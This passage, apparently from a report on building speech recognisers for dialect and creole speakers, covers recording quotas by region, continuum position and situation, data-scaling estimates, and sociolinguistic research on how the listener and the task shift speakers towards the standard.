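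The situations in which people are recorded can also make a recogniser seem to work better for one group than another. Markl and McNulty describe a study of broadcast news in which recognisers did better on women than on men. Women in those recordings were more often newsreaders and interviewers, who spoke formally, while men were more often interviewees, who spoke spontaneously. Labelling the situation in step 2 lets the auditor compare groups of speakers in the same situation.

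Sound quality is harder to dismiss than speaking rate, and poor sound can either shrink or widen the gaps between groups. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the audio, the gaps between ethnic groups shrank on all nine recognisers because every group's results were bad. Moderate noise had the opposite effect on Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, whose error rates had differed least across accents in clean sound. Its error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. An audit that uses only clean studio recordings can therefore miss a gap that appears in a noisier place, such as a kitchen. The test recordings should have about as much noise as the place where people will use the recogniser.

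Serditova and Tang estimated the noise in each of their recordings, and their best statistical model of the errors did not include it. But they had already set aside the errors they attributed to noise. Recording conditions are more likely to distort comparisons between separately made collections. Mojarad and Tang cite 2024 work by Li, Cohen and Pakhomov on how these conditions can distort measured racial gaps, and they accept that the problem affects their own result. Planners making new recordings can largely avoid it by using the same microphones everywhere and spreading the poor rooms across regions and groups.

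## Deciding which regions, varieties and situations to record

After an audit, planners know whose speech the recogniser gets wrong. They then have to decide how many hours to record, from whom and in what situations. A coverage plan sets this out as a table in which each cell gives the number of hours for one combination of region, position on the continuum and situation of use.

### Setting the hours

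The situations recorded should match the recogniser's planned uses. Hutchinson and colleagues want theirs to handle dictation, voice searches, commands to virtual assistants, and the transcription of voicemail, meetings, podcasts and videos. A smaller project might plan for one or two of these.

In an invented example, a community has three regions, and its recogniser will transcribe voice messages to relatives and calls to a health service. The planners can record 200 hours. They sort speech into only two positions, lighter (nearer the standard) and heavier, so the three regions, two positions and two situations make 12 cells. For simplicity, messages make up a quarter of the speech everywhere and calls the rest.

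| Region and position (invented) | Share of all speech | Proportional quota, messages / calls | Quota with a 10-hour minimum, messages / calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, lighter | 48% | 24 / 72 hours | 20 / 39 hours |
| City, heavier | 12% | 6 / 18 | 12 / 17 |
| Inland towns, lighter | 18% | 9 / 27 | 14 / 21 |
| Inland towns, heavier | 12% | 6 / 18 | 12 / 17 |
| Remote north, lighter | 2% | 1 / 3 | 10 / 11 |
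| Remote north, heavier | 8% | 4 / 12 | 12 / 15 |

Heavier speech in messages from the remote north makes up 2% of the total (a quarter of 8%), so a proportional quota gives it 4 of the 200 hours. The other method first reserves 10 hours for each cell, which uses 120 hours, then divides the remaining 80 by share. This gives the same cell 10 + 1.6 hours, or about 12.

Proportional quotas suit a planner who wants the collection to mirror the community, but they allocate 96 hours to lighter city speech, which existing recognisers probably handle best. The minimum raises the total for heavier speech from 64 to 85 hours, mostly by cutting lighter city calls from 72 hours to 39.

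A minimum can also waste hours. In the example, it assigns 21 hours to lighter speech in the remote north, which is only 2% of the total. The planners could merge those two cells, or ask people from the region whether anyone there talks that way. If nobody does, the planners should delete the cells, because filling them would mean asking people to speak in a way they normally don't.

Every cell needs a minimum number of speakers as well, because ten hours could come from twenty people or from two.

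*RegSpeech12* (Hassan, Hossain et al., 2025) describes a collection of Bengali speech from 12 regions of Bangladesh that became very uneven. The researchers chose districts partly for their distance from each other and partly because they knew people there who could help. They checked for imbalances during collection and asked for more recordings to correct them. Even so, 36 of the 100 hours came from Sylhet and only an hour and a quarter from Noakhali. The Sylhet recordings cover 46 places, but those from Rangpur, Barishal and Sandwip cover one place each. A tenth of the clips went into the test set, which left Noakhali with 28 test clips, or eight minutes of speech, too little to show whether a recogniser works there.

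Better software can't always make up later for a shortage of recordings in one dialect. *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)* (2026) concerns computer-generated voices, which also learn from recordings. Irish has three main dialects: Ulster in the north, Connacht in the west and Munster in the south. Software classified 8,451 of the 12,311 clips as leaning towards Munster and 229 as leaning towards Ulster. When the developers trained the voice further on the Ulster clips, its quality fell and it still didn't sound like Ulster Irish.

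### Is one line from basilect to acrolect enough?

The recording plan needs to specify region as well as distance from the standard, because two speakers who are equally far from the standard can speak quite differently from each other. In the north of Australia, heavier Aboriginal English is close to Kriol, while in the southwest some words come from Nyungar. Ten hours of "heavy" speech recorded in Alice Springs may therefore not cover the heavy speech of Perth.

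Linguists disagree over whether there is one Aboriginal English or several, which affects how many regions need recording. Recordings from Queensland should be quite useful for speakers in Western Australia if there is only one variety, but if there are several, each may need its own full set. Hutchinson and colleagues leave the question open and plan to cover four areas: the southwest of Western Australia, the Pilbara in the state's north, Queensland, and Alice Springs. They cite differences in words and grammar, and also a social reason, that Aboriginal English expresses people's ties to particular ancestries.

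Planners can test the practical side of the dispute without settling it. Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, did so for Irish, which has no single spoken standard. They trained a recogniser on 143.5 hours of speech with nearly equal amounts of each dialect, then trained it again with each dialect left out in turn. Leaving out Ulster speech raised the WER for Ulster speakers from 26.3% to 46.1%, and leaving out Munster speech raised it for Munster speakers from 20.0% to 35.8%. The WER for Connacht speakers rose much less when their dialect was left out, from 23.7% to 30.5%, so training on the other two dialects partly made up for its absence. Each removal also cut the training data by about a third, which accounts for some of each rise. A project on Aboriginal English could run the same test on its first recordings by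 leaving out those from Queensland and measuring how much the WER rises for Queensland speakers.

Linguists also disagree about how to define the ends of the creole continuum. Irvine-Sobers finds four senses of "acrolect" in writing about Jamaica, and each would lead a planner to record different people.

| What makes speech acrolectal | Whom a planner would record |
|---|---|
| Its structure: it has the forms furthest from the creole | Anyone whose speech has few creole forms |
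| How people acquired it: as a learned version of standard English | People who learned English at school |
| Who speaks it, and where | Educated, high-status people on formal occasions |
| Which English institutions accept | People whose speech schools, broadcasters and employers treat as a model |

Irvine-Sobers draws on the last two to define the acrolect as the English that people at the top of Jamaican society have made normal through public and formal use, and expects it to differ from other standard Englishes mainly in pronunciation.

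An earlier study by Irvine-Sobers shows how sorting people by structure can go wrong. Among 32 educated people from two affluent suburbs of Kingston, those in the suburb with more white, Syrian and Chinese residents were much more likely to say "kyat" for "cat", which many linguists treat as a creole pronunciation. People in the other suburb, who were mostly Black, tended to say "cat". A planner who used this feature to find speakers of the basilect would therefore have chosen some of the wealthiest people in the city.

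A person's grammar and pronunciation can also fall at different points on the continuum. Irvine-Sobers cites the linguist John Rickford's conclusion that in Guyana pronunciation varies gradually along the continuum, while grammar separates social groups more sharply. One of Rickford's examples is a barrister who pronounced "them" with a "d" while summing up in court.

Hassan and colleagues describe the speech of Habiganj as close to standard Bengali and that of Rangpur as clearly different, especially in vocabulary. But by their count, 61% of the words from Habiganj are missing from the standard dictionary, compared with 52% of those from Rangpur. This may be because transcribers respelled ordinary words to match the local pronunciation, so the words no longer matched their dictionary entries.

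For planning, it is enough to divide each region's speech into two or three rough levels, from light to heavy. People will not always speak as heavily or as lightly as planned, so after recording, the team can score pronunciation and grammar separately and correct the labels.

### Deciding who counts as a speaker

Some projects also set criteria for who counts as a speaker of a variety. Hutchinson and colleagues needed examples of Aboriginal English to write guidelines for transcribers, so an Indigenous team collected 776 YouTube videos, totalling about 111 hours. The team counted people as speakers of Aboriginal English only if they used at least two features that distinguish it from standard Australian English. It accepted a video only if such speakers did at least half the talking, and preferred 70% or more.

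The rule suited its purpose, because guidelines for transcribing distinctive forms need examples of those forms. It also kept out standard Australian English spoken by Aboriginal people. If used to select training data, though, it would exclude some of the lightest speakers, who may use few or no distinguishing features in a given video. The field workers who threw out creole samples for being "too English" made the same mistake.

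People who say little are also more likely to fail the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a light speaker uses a distinguishing feature once a minute on average, at random moments. A two-minute clip then has a 41% chance of containing fewer than two. For a heavy speaker who uses four a minute, the chance is 0.3%. Light speakers fail even more often if the two features must be different. Topic also affects the result, since some features occur only in certain kinds of sentence.

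If the test data excludes speakers who use few dialect features, nobody will measure how well the recogniser works for them. It is safer to include people because they belong to the community and to label the dialect features they use. The team can still use the labels to find sessions in which everyone spoke standard English, then decide whether those people normally talk that way or had shifted from their usual speech.

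Even without the rule, the videos would cover only part of the range. Arts and culture, personal blogs, education and activism make up two thirds of the hours, while comedy has only two hours and gaming has none. Most of the videos are unscripted, but everyone in them is speaking in public. Hutchinson and colleagues do not claim that the videos represent private messages.

### Why situation needs its own quota

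If a plan sets quotas only for region and position, they could all be filled with interviews or reading. Wormald and Harrington note that recognisers consistently do worse on spontaneous speech than on planned speech. Some of the best figures on the difference come from Singapore.

Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, includes words from several of the country's other languages. The government's National Speech Corpus contains about 10,000 hours of speech from around 1,000 Singaporeans, divided into parts by task. In *Advancing Singlish Understanding*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on six of the parts before and after training it further on recordings from all six.

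| Part of the corpus | Training hours | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English sentences, read aloud | 3,300 | 6.9% | 4.4% |
| Sentences with local names and terms, read aloud | 3,200 | 31.9% | 3.8% |
| Conversations about daily life and during games | 741 | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| Conversations that mix English with Mandarin, Malay or Tamil | 70 | 47.5% | 29.8% |
| Debates, talk about finance, and emotional speech | 168 | 22.0% | 20.6% |
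| Scenarios about hotels, banks and public services | 697 | 17.5% | 24.0% |

Whisper's error rate rose from 6.9% on standard sentences to 30.0% on everyday conversation, but this increase combines the effect of casual speech with the effect of having two people talk. The service scenarios are a fairer comparison because they are also conversations, and Whisper's error rate on them was 17.5%. Differences in recording conditions may explain some of the gap between 17.5% and 30.0%, but a planner who recorded only service calls would still be testing on easier material than family talk.

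Read speech did solve the problem of local names and terms, which caused most of the errors in the second row. Further training nearly eliminated those errors. Recognition of everyday conversation improved much less, but it also had far fewer hours of training data. About four fifths of the training hours were read speech, and mixed-language conversations, which had the highest error rate, had the fewest hours.

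Whisper got worse on the service scenarios even after training on 697 hours of matching speech. The recordings were probably not to blame, because another recogniser, which combined Whisper's encoder with a large language model, was trained on the same collection and reached a 13.4% error rate. Wang and colleagues do not explain why Whisper got worse. Recording suitable speech for a situation does not guarantee that a particular recogniser will improve there.

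Emergency calls are a harder case. *TRIDENT*, a design for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, rests on the claim that stress pushes callers towards the basilect. The argument is that speakers who grew up with Patois need mental effort to suppress it when they use standard English, and fear uses up their capacity for that effort. An office worker who speaks standard English all day might therefore call for help in Patois when the house floods. The recogniser would then be least accurate during emergencies, when errors are most serious.

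The evidence for this is indirect. *TRIDENT* cites David Green's 1998 theory of how bilinguals suppress one language while using another, and a 2009 study by Gollan and Ferreira of bilinguals who switched languages by choice. It also cites Patrick's 1999 study for the claim that stress affects where on the continuum Jamaicans speak. The two works on bilinguals deal with separate languages, whereas Patois and English form a continuum. The basilect is also not everyone's strongest variety. If most Jamaicans mainly speak the mesolect, as Patrick holds, the theory predicts that many would fall back on the mesolect instead.

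Experiments also cast doubt on the middle step of the argument. *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load* reviews studies in which people did two tasks at once. In some, the extra load made people worse at ignoring distractions, but later work found that load did not always weaken this kind of control.

Irvine-Sobers mentions colonial writers, including Lady Nugent in the early 1800s, who reported that white Jamaicans lapsed into Creole in "moments of excitement". These old anecdotes offer some support for the idea that distressed callers may shift towards Creole, but a caller is also talking to an official, which could push speech the other way. *TRIDENT* has not been tested on real Caribbean emergency calls, and its developers know of no collection of such speech. They trained their recogniser on about 28,000 clips from BBC Caribbean broadcasts.

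Emergency speech deserves its own quota because fear changes the voice, even if callers keep to their usual variety. *TRIDENT* cites an analysis of real emergency recordings in which average pitch rose from 124 to 200 hertz. Acted or playful speech may not be close enough to real emergency speech to replace it. The developers planned to collect stressed speech through a game but accept that the stress of a game differs from real distress. They also cite a study in which software identified emotions correctly 63% of the time in a standard research collection and 46% of the time in real emergency calls.

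A planner who cannot get permission to use real emergency calls should leave that cell of the recording plan empty and report the gap. Counting calm interviews towards it would make the plan look complete when it isn't.

### What more hours buy

The only published figures on how Jamaican Patois recognition improves with data come from songs. Madden and colleagues cut songs into 5,110 clips of 30 seconds and transcribed them by hand. Whisper Large had a word error rate of 89% on these clips. Whisper Medium's rate was 40% after training on 20 hours and 30% after 40 hours.

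In their formula, WER is proportional to hours raised to the power −0.269. Halving the error rate with data alone therefore requires 2^(1/0.269), or about 13, times as many hours. Going from 30% to 15% would take about 13 × 40 = 520 hours.

That estimate is less certain than the formula makes it look, because the four Whisper sizes did not benefit equally from more data. The last column below shows the same calculation for each size, using only its results at 20 and 40 hours.

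| Version of Whisper | WER at 20 hours | WER at 40 hours | Hours needed to halve the WER, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.79 | 0.70 | 53 |
| Base | 0.69 | 0.58 | 16 |
| Small | 0.51 | 0.41 | 9 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.30 | 5 |

The formula's 13 is a compromise between these. If the medium version continued on its own trend, it would reach 15% at about 210 hours, but two results are a weak basis for predicting that far ahead. The formula also assumes that errors keep falling at the same rate however much data there is, but the experiments stopped at 40 hours.

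Songs are a poor guide to conversation. Performers rehearse their words, fit them to a rhythm and repeat the chorus, all of which could make songs easier to learn, while instruments and stretched vowels make them harder. Songs also lack the interruptions, unfinished sentences and mumbled answers of family conversation. Error rates on family conversation could therefore be higher or lower than on songs, and could fall faster or slower with more data.

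Recordings of real calls give a more useful estimate. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues, 2025) used calls to an advice charity in north-east Scotland and a housing association in the south-east. Training Whisper large-v3 on 47 hours of the charity's calls cut its WER on other calls to the charity from 33.6% to 24.0%. For the housing association, 46 hours cut it from 22.2% to 17.3%.

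Some of the benefit carried over to the other region. The version trained on the housing calls brought the charity's rate down to 30.8%, a little under a third of the improvement that the charity's own calls gave. The proportion was about the same in the other direction. Some of this shared benefit may have nothing to do with Scottish speech, since both sets were telephone calls and the recogniser also learned the transcribers' habits, such as whether they wrote "all right" or "alright". Still, calls from one region clearly could not replace calls from the neighbouring one.

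The extra training also introduced new errors. On sentences read in various British and Irish accents, the retrained versions transcribed "mutually assured destruction" as "neutrally assured destruction" and "snowing" as "now ending". Torgbi and colleagues think the recogniser had begun to rely too much on sound and too little on context. The overall word error rate on these sentences rose only from 3.6% to 4.0%, and the difference disappeared after they standardised spelling, spacing and dates. A planner would notice such errors only by keeping a test set of speech that the recogniser already handled well.

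### Equal hours, unequal results

Lonergan and colleagues showed that recording the same number of hours from every region may not give equal accuracy. They began with 16 hours of read speech from each Irish dialect, plus about 5 hours from non-native speakers. They then added 30 hours of mostly conversational broadcast speech from one dialect at a time, and finally from all three.

| Training data in Lonergan and colleagues' test | WER, Ulster | WER, Connacht | WER, Munster |
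|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours, 53.5 in total | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| 30 more hours of Ulster | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| 30 more hours of Connacht | 34.9% | 28.8% | 26.3% |
| 30 more hours of Munster | 34.5% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| 30 more hours of each, 143.5 in total | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |

Ulster speakers had the highest error rate in every row. Nearly tripling the data while keeping it balanced lowered everyone's errors but only narrowed the gap between Ulster and Munster from 6.7 points to 6.3. Adding only Ulster speech reduced the gap to 5.2 points and gave the lowest average error rate of the three single-dialect additions. The rates are high partly because the researchers left out a separate language model, which might have favoured one dialect.

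Connacht speech lowered the average error rate least, although Connacht lies between the other two dialects and its speech might be expected to help with both. Recording mostly mesolectal speech could likewise fail to serve both ends of a creole continuum. Irish dialects are not a creole continuum, and the test set was only 2.5 hours of read speech, so this result is a reason to test that approach rather than reject it.

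Lonergan and colleagues concluded that planners could weight dialects unequally from the start, and chose to focus on Ulster next. According to *Fotheidil* (2025), a paper on a transcription system for Irish, their group, ABAIR, still aims to cover each variety adequately and scores its speech recognisers on each one.

Under the scaling formula, small groups should also get more than their share of the hours, even if the planner cares only about the average error rate, because an extra hour helps more where there are few hours already. Suppose two groups are equally hard to recognise and each benefits only from its own recordings. With Madden's exponent, the planner gets the lowest average error rate by dividing the hours in proportion to each group's population share raised to the power 1/(1 + 0.269), or 0.79. A group with 10% of the population would get 15% of the hours. Equal error rates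 would require half the hours for each group, and a group that was harder to recognise would need more than half.

Recording in two rounds makes sense because nobody knows beforehand how hard each group's speech will be to recognise, or how much training on one group's speech will improve recognition of another's. In the invented plan, the team could first record the guaranteed 10 hours for each of the 12 cells, set part of each aside for testing, and train a recogniser on the rest. It would then use the remaining 80 hours to record more speech for the cells with the highest error rates, after checking that poor sound or faulty transcripts were not the cause.

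## How recording conditions move speakers towards the standard

Planners can reserve twelve hours for strongly dialectal speech from a remote region, recruit the right people, and still record twelve hours of speech closer to the standard. People change how they talk depending on the listener and the task, sometimes greatly. Alim (2005), in *'You Know My Steez'*, reported that four Californian teenagers left out "is" or "are" in 11% of the possible places when talking to white strangers and in 80% when talking among Black friends.

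### The observer's paradox

When Labov studied the English of New York's Lower East Side in the early 1960s, he needed a random sample of residents and a similar structured interview for each, so that he could compare many speakers fairly. But as he explained in *The Isolation of Contextual Styles* (1972), an interview normally produces only careful speech, and the same person may talk quite differently the rest of the time. He ranked the interview as less formal than a public address or a first job interview, but more formal than conversation with friends or family.

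Labov could easily hear casual speech in bars, on the subway and at the beach, and listening unnoticed would have avoided the effect of the interview. But people who go to bars, or who talk loudly enough in restaurants to be overheard, don't represent a city, and neither do a researcher's friends. Researchers who want a representative sample therefore usually have to interview people, who then tend to speak carefully.

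Labov noted that an interview is especially formal when its stated subject is the speaker's language. His later projects used broader subjects, such as "common-sense learning", but this made little difference because one person still asked questions and another answered them. Sessions that collect speech for a recogniser usually have language as their stated subject too, since the participants have to know what they are contributing.

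Careful speech can also be a poor guide to any everyday variety, even a more standard one. *Dialects and Style*, a textbook chapter (Wolfram and Schilling, 2015), reports that the New Yorkers' vowels formed a less regular system in formal speech than in casual speech. Lower-middle-class New Yorkers also overshot the standard when reading word lists, pronouncing the "r" in words like "farm" more often than upper-middle-class New Yorkers did. Recordings of careful speech may therefore contain mixtures of forms that are rare in ordinary conversation.

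### Three accounts of why people shift

Labov's own explanation was that people's speech becomes more standard as they pay more attention to how they are talking. He designed interviews to raise that attention in stages, from conversation to a reading passage, then a list of words, and finally pairs of words such as "god" and "guard", which some New Yorkers pronounced alike. Speakers from every class used fewer stigmatised forms, such as "t" for "th", as the tasks became more formal. Within the conversation, Labov classed speech as casual when people went off on a tangent, spoke to a third person or told an emotional story, for example about nearly dying.

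When a mother breaks off the interview to speak to her child, her listener changes as well as her attention to her speech. Allan Bell's *Language style as audience design* (1984) argues that the listener is what matters, and that people design their speech mainly for the person they are addressing and less for others they know can hear them. On this account, topics affect style because speakers associate them with certain listeners. Talk about education, for example, may be more standard because it calls educated people to mind. Speakers can also aim their style at an absent group they want to identify with.

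Bell built on accommodation theory, an account of speakers' motives that the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in 1973. People converge on the listener's way of speaking when they want approval or want to be understood, provided the benefit seems to outweigh the drawbacks. They diverge when they want to stress their own group's identity or keep their distance. The three accounts lead to different expectations for a recording session.

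| Change in the session | Attention to speech | Audience design | Accommodation theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same stranger asks for a frightening story instead of opinions | Less standard, because the speaker becomes absorbed | Little change, unless the story calls other listeners to mind | Little change while the speaker still wants the stranger's approval |
| A friend who speaks the variety replaces the stranger | Less standard if the speaker relaxes | Less standard | Less standard if the speaker wants to show closeness |
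| The stranger asks the speaker to show how local people talk | More standard, because speech is now the topic | Possibly heavier than usual, with the style aimed at an absent group | Possibly heavier than usual, to stress belonging to the group |

Labov drew support from an experiment by the psychologist George Mahl, who played noise through earphones so that speakers couldn't hear themselves, and also had them face away from the interviewer. Labov counted how often one of the speakers used a standard "th" sound instead of a "t" or "d". Bell later re-examined the figures, estimating some of them from published results.

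| Share of standard "th" sounds, one speaker | Facing the interviewer | Facing away |
|---|---|---|
| Words like "them", quiet | 82% | 78% |
| Words like "them", noise | 69% | 65% |
| Words like "thing", quiet | 96% | 72% |
| Words like "thing", noise | 86% | 77% |

Bell concluded that, on balance, not seeing the interviewer mattered more than not hearing one's own voice. Averaged over the table, turning away from the interviewer lowered the standard share by about 10 points, and noise lowered it by about 8. That difference is too small to be conclusive for a single speaker. Turning away might also make people pay less attention to their speech.

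Bell's recordings of New Zealand newsreaders are better evidence. Some of the newsreaders alternated between two stations during the day, working in the same studios. They sounded more British on the national station and more like New Zealanders on the community station, often when reading the same script. Differences in how much attention they paid to their speech are unlikely to explain this. Reading aloud also has no single style, since it can vary with the audience readers have in mind.

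Speakers can also move away from the standard when they pay more attention to their speech. Bell cites John Rickford's observation that speakers sometimes pay more attention when they shift towards a basilectal creole. Someone who normally speaks mesolectal Jamaican might have to concentrate to produce basilectal forms on request. On Ocracoke, an island off North Carolina, some residents perform an exaggerated version of the local dialect for visitors, including linguists, saying "hoi toid" for "high tide". Asking speakers to record "authentic" dialect could therefore push their speech too far from the standard, which would also misrepresent how the community talks.

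Bell treats attention as at most a mechanism by which listeners affect speech. People take more care when the listener is important, and that care changes how they speak. His account seems right as a general theory, but Labov's ranking of tasks is still useful to planners. Wolfram and Schilling point out that the ranking held up in a large body of interviews from Philadelphia, and a recording session is much like an interview. Planners can expect both the task and the listener to affect speech.

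### Reading, interviews and one teenager

Walt Wolfram's 1969 study of Detroit provides the best-known figures on how the task affects speech. According to Alim, the Black speakers in it left out "is" or "are" in 41.8% of the possible places in interviews and in 7.9% when they read aloud. Alim cautions that reading differs from conversation because the reader has nobody to respond to. Some of the 34-point difference may also arise because readers simply say the words on the page. The cause hardly matters for training data, because an hour of reading would contain only about a fifth as many examples of the omission as an hour of interview with the same number of possible places.

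Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox studied the effect of the listener by comparing two interviews with a teenager from East Palo Alto, California, whom they called Foxy Boston. *African American Vernacular English in California* (Rickford, 2015) summarises the results.

| Feature of Foxy's speech | Familiar Black interviewer, 1990 | Unfamiliar white interviewer, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| "Is" or "are" left out | 70% (197 of 283) | 40% (70 of 176) |
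| Verb "-s" left out, as in "she walk" | 73% (83 of 114) | 36% (45 of 124) |
| "Be" for habitual actions | 241 per hour | 78 per hour |

Anyone who had only the 1991 interview would have formed a very different idea of how Foxy talked. But the comparison can't isolate the cause. Alim objects that the Black interviewer was also the familiar one, so race and familiarity changed together. The interviews also differed in who else was present. Three Black teenagers from the neighbourhood took part in the 1990 interview, while the white interviewer, a graduate student, spoke to Foxy alone.

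Age could also account for some of Foxy's thirty-point drop between 1990 and 1991, though that would be a lot for one year. She left out "is" or "are" 90% of the time at 13, in 1986, and 35% of the time at 34, when one of those neighbourhood teenagers interviewed her again. A low rate in a recording of an older speaker may therefore be that person's normal speech and not a sign of shifting towards the standard.

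A familiar interviewer does not guarantee everyday speech. Wolfram and Schilling describe another session with the same Black interviewers in which Foxy used relatively few dialect features. That session was less relaxed, and she was attending a mostly white high school and had been to motivational programmes that promoted standard English. With the white interviewer, she used many more dialect features when the conversation turned to dating and boys. Rickford and McNair-Knox found that the listener made more difference than the topic, but only when they excluded comparisons with fewer than 30 opportunities to use a feature.

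It is also unclear what Foxy was responding to in her interviewers. Rickford thinks it was personal characteristics such as race and familiarity, rather than how they spoke. Wolfram and Schilling read the same study as evidence that she could adjust to an interviewer's general way of speaking, though not to how often the interviewer used each feature. Ralph Fasold's 1972 study of Washington supports Rickford's view. Black speakers there used more dialect forms with Black interviewers, even though most of those interviewers spoke standard English or something close to it.

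### Four teenagers and eight strangers

Alim's study separated race from familiarity by making all the interviewers strangers. The speakers were four Black 17-year-olds, two girls and two boys, from a community next to East Palo Alto that Alim calls Sunnyside. Each talked with the same eight Stanford students, one for every combination of race (Black or white), gender, and knowledge of hip hop, for a total of 32 conversations. Alim also recorded the teenagers among their Black friends. The table includes figures from Rickford's summary, with the number of possible places in brackets.

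| Listeners | "Is" or "are" left out | Verb "-s" left out |
|---|---|---|
| White strangers | 11% (718) | 19% (394) |
| Black strangers | 37% (819) | 40% (540) |
| Black friends | 80% (235) | 85% (61) |

With familiarity held constant, how often the teenagers left out "is" or "are" still differed by 26 percentage points depending on the listener's race. Rickford cites a 1999 study of twelve women and girls in Oakland, in which the rates were 11% for the lower middle class and 38% for the lower working class. Among the Sunnyside teenagers, changing the race of a stranger who was listening therefore made about as much difference as there was between those two classes. A planner who sampled social classes carefully but ignored the interviewer could lose much of the variation the sampling was meant to capture.

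The grammar of the sentence also affects the figures. The teenagers left out "are" more often than "is", and they left out either word far more often before "gon" ("going to") than before a noun. A conversation with more talk about future plans would therefore have a higher rate even if the speakers' style hadn't changed. To allow for this, Alim used a statistical model that gives each condition a weight between 0 and 1. A weight above 0.5 means the condition favours leaving the word out. The weights were 0.72 for Black listeners and 0.26 for white listeners, 0.64 for male listeners and 0.33 for female listeners, and 0.62 for listeners who knew hip hop and 0.35 for those who didn't.

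The listener's race affected how all four teenagers spoke, but only the boys shifted according to the listener's gender. The listener's knowledge of hip hop affected everyone except Amira, who told one of the students she was more "a child of R&B" and who shifted most by race. Across the group, the white man who knew hip hop ranked slightly above the Black woman who did not, so race alone did not determine the ranking.

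These details are based on very few people. Only one student represented each combination of traits, and the white man who knew hip hop may simply have been easy to talk to. The comparison by race is firmer, with four students on each side, but it still depends on the personalities of eight people.

The jump from 37% to 80% is also hard to attribute to familiarity alone. The friends were the teenagers' own age, came from the same community and talked as a group, while the strangers were university students who met them one at a time. Alim also didn't record the teenagers with a white person they knew well, so the study can't show how far familiarity might make up for a difference in race.

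The results hold for more than one feature. Both Foxy and the Sunnyside teenagers left out the verb "-s" less often with white strangers, and the Sunnyside group used habitual and related kinds of "be" 56 times with Black strangers and 16 times with white ones. The evidence is narrow, however, because all five speakers were Black teenagers from neighbouring communities in the San Francisco Bay Area.

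### Two studies that found no shift in "is" and "are"

Labov and colleagues' 1968 study of New York found that Black male adolescents left out "is" and "are" about as often in one-to-one interviews as in groups. John Baugh reached a similar result in the 1970s in Pacoima, in greater Los Angeles. He worked for several summers as a lifeguard at a community pool there and collected 88 hours of speech. His nine main speakers were aged 21 to 54, and he sorted their conversations by whether the speaker knew the other person and whether that person spoke African American English. The figures below are weights like Alim's.

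| Listener in Baugh's study | "Is" left out | "r" dropped after a vowel | Verb "-s" left out | Possessive "-s" left out | Plural "-s" left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, speaks the variety | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Unfamiliar, speaks the variety | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Familiar, doesn't speak it | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Unfamiliar, doesn't speak it | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

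The weights for "is" barely change, and Baugh suggested that whether people leave it out depends mainly on the grammar of the sentence. But the same adults clearly shifted on the other four features. Someone who checked these recordings only for missing "is" would have wrongly concluded that the listener made no difference.

In Baugh's table, familiarity also matters more than a shared variety. For all three kinds of "-s", speakers favoured the dialect form more with a familiar person who did not speak the variety than with a stranger who did. This doesn't contradict Alim's finding on race, because Alim compared only strangers with one another and had no familiar listener who did not speak the variety.

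Alim speculates that age explains the disagreement over "is" and "are", since Baugh recorded adults and Alim recorded adolescents. Age could account for Baugh's result but not the New York one, because the New York speakers were also adolescents. A more likely explanation for the New York result is that Labov's team changed the number of people present, while Alim changed who the speakers talked to, from friends to university students. Labov's team located most of its groups through John Lewis, a participant-observer who lived in the area, so the one-to-one interviews may have felt less like meetings with outsiders. Labov's change might then have had little effect, while Alim's had a large one. Nobody has tested this by repeating both comparisons with the same speakers.

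### Which features shift, and where

Speakers don't shift every feature equally. Rickford and McNair-Knox found no significant difference between the interviews in two of the five features they examined in Foxy's speech. They suggest that frequent, noticeable features are the most likely to shift, and that rare ones that escape attention, such as leaving out the possessive "-s" ("Janet book"), are the least likely. On Ocracoke, performers exaggerate the vowel of "tide" but not their equally local vowel in "down". On Smith Island in Maryland the pattern is reversed, because there people regard the vowel of "down" as the sign of the island.

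Some features hardly shift at all. Bell mentions American dialects in which "hock" and "hawk" sound the same in every style. A recogniser may therefore still learn some of the local accent from recordings of people who have shifted, but those recordings may contain too little of the grammar and pronunciation that the community notices. For the same reason, a local accent in a recording is weak evidence that the speaker was talking as they do at home.

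These effects probably run in the same direction in Jamaica and Aboriginal Australia, where the standard has similar prestige in schools and offices, but the sizes measured in these studies can't be applied there. A Jamaican who speaks across much of the continuum from Patois to standard English can shift further than the speakers in these studies, or may treat Patois as the respectable choice in some settings. Meyerhoff et al., writing about minority languages, argue that researchers need to understand what counts as "standard" and "prestige" locally before the usual notion of style is much help. In some communities, the planners may first have to find out which way a nervous speaker would shift.

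### Speech addressed to machines

Speakers have reasons to shift towards the standard even when they are talking to a phone and have no human listener to impress. Under accommodation theory, people converge to be understood as well as to win approval, and being understood is the whole purpose of talking to a device. Under audience design, they would adjust their speech to suit the kind of listener they imagine the device to be.

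Interviews with speakers of Aboriginal English, led by Indigenous researchers in a project at the University of Western Australia, fit both ideas. In *'We gotta act white'* (Rodriguez Louro, 2025), people said they had to use a "customer service voice" or a "professional white voice" with their devices. Most adult speakers are used to switching how they speak at work or at the doctor's, but they were now also doing it at home, for example to phone a friend while cooking.

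Some interviewees blamed themselves when a device failed. One thought "maybe it's because I have a low IQ", whereas earlier studies found that speakers of mainstream English tend to blame the technology. People who believe the fault is theirs have more reason to change how they talk than to complain to the company. But changing how they talk doesn't always help. Tina tried in vain to play "Bindi Bindi" by Gina Williams, an Aboriginal artist. The title is the Nyungar word for butterfly, so Tina couldn't make it more standard without asking for a different song. The article doesn't give the number of interviewees, so it doesn't show how common these experiences are.

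*This Wasn't Made for Me*, an American survey published in April 2026, analysed answers from 215 self-described speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. In Atlanta, where most respondents were Black, 58% said they changed the way they spoke or switched varieties when a device failed to understand them. The questionnaire at the other three sites divided this answer into more specific options.

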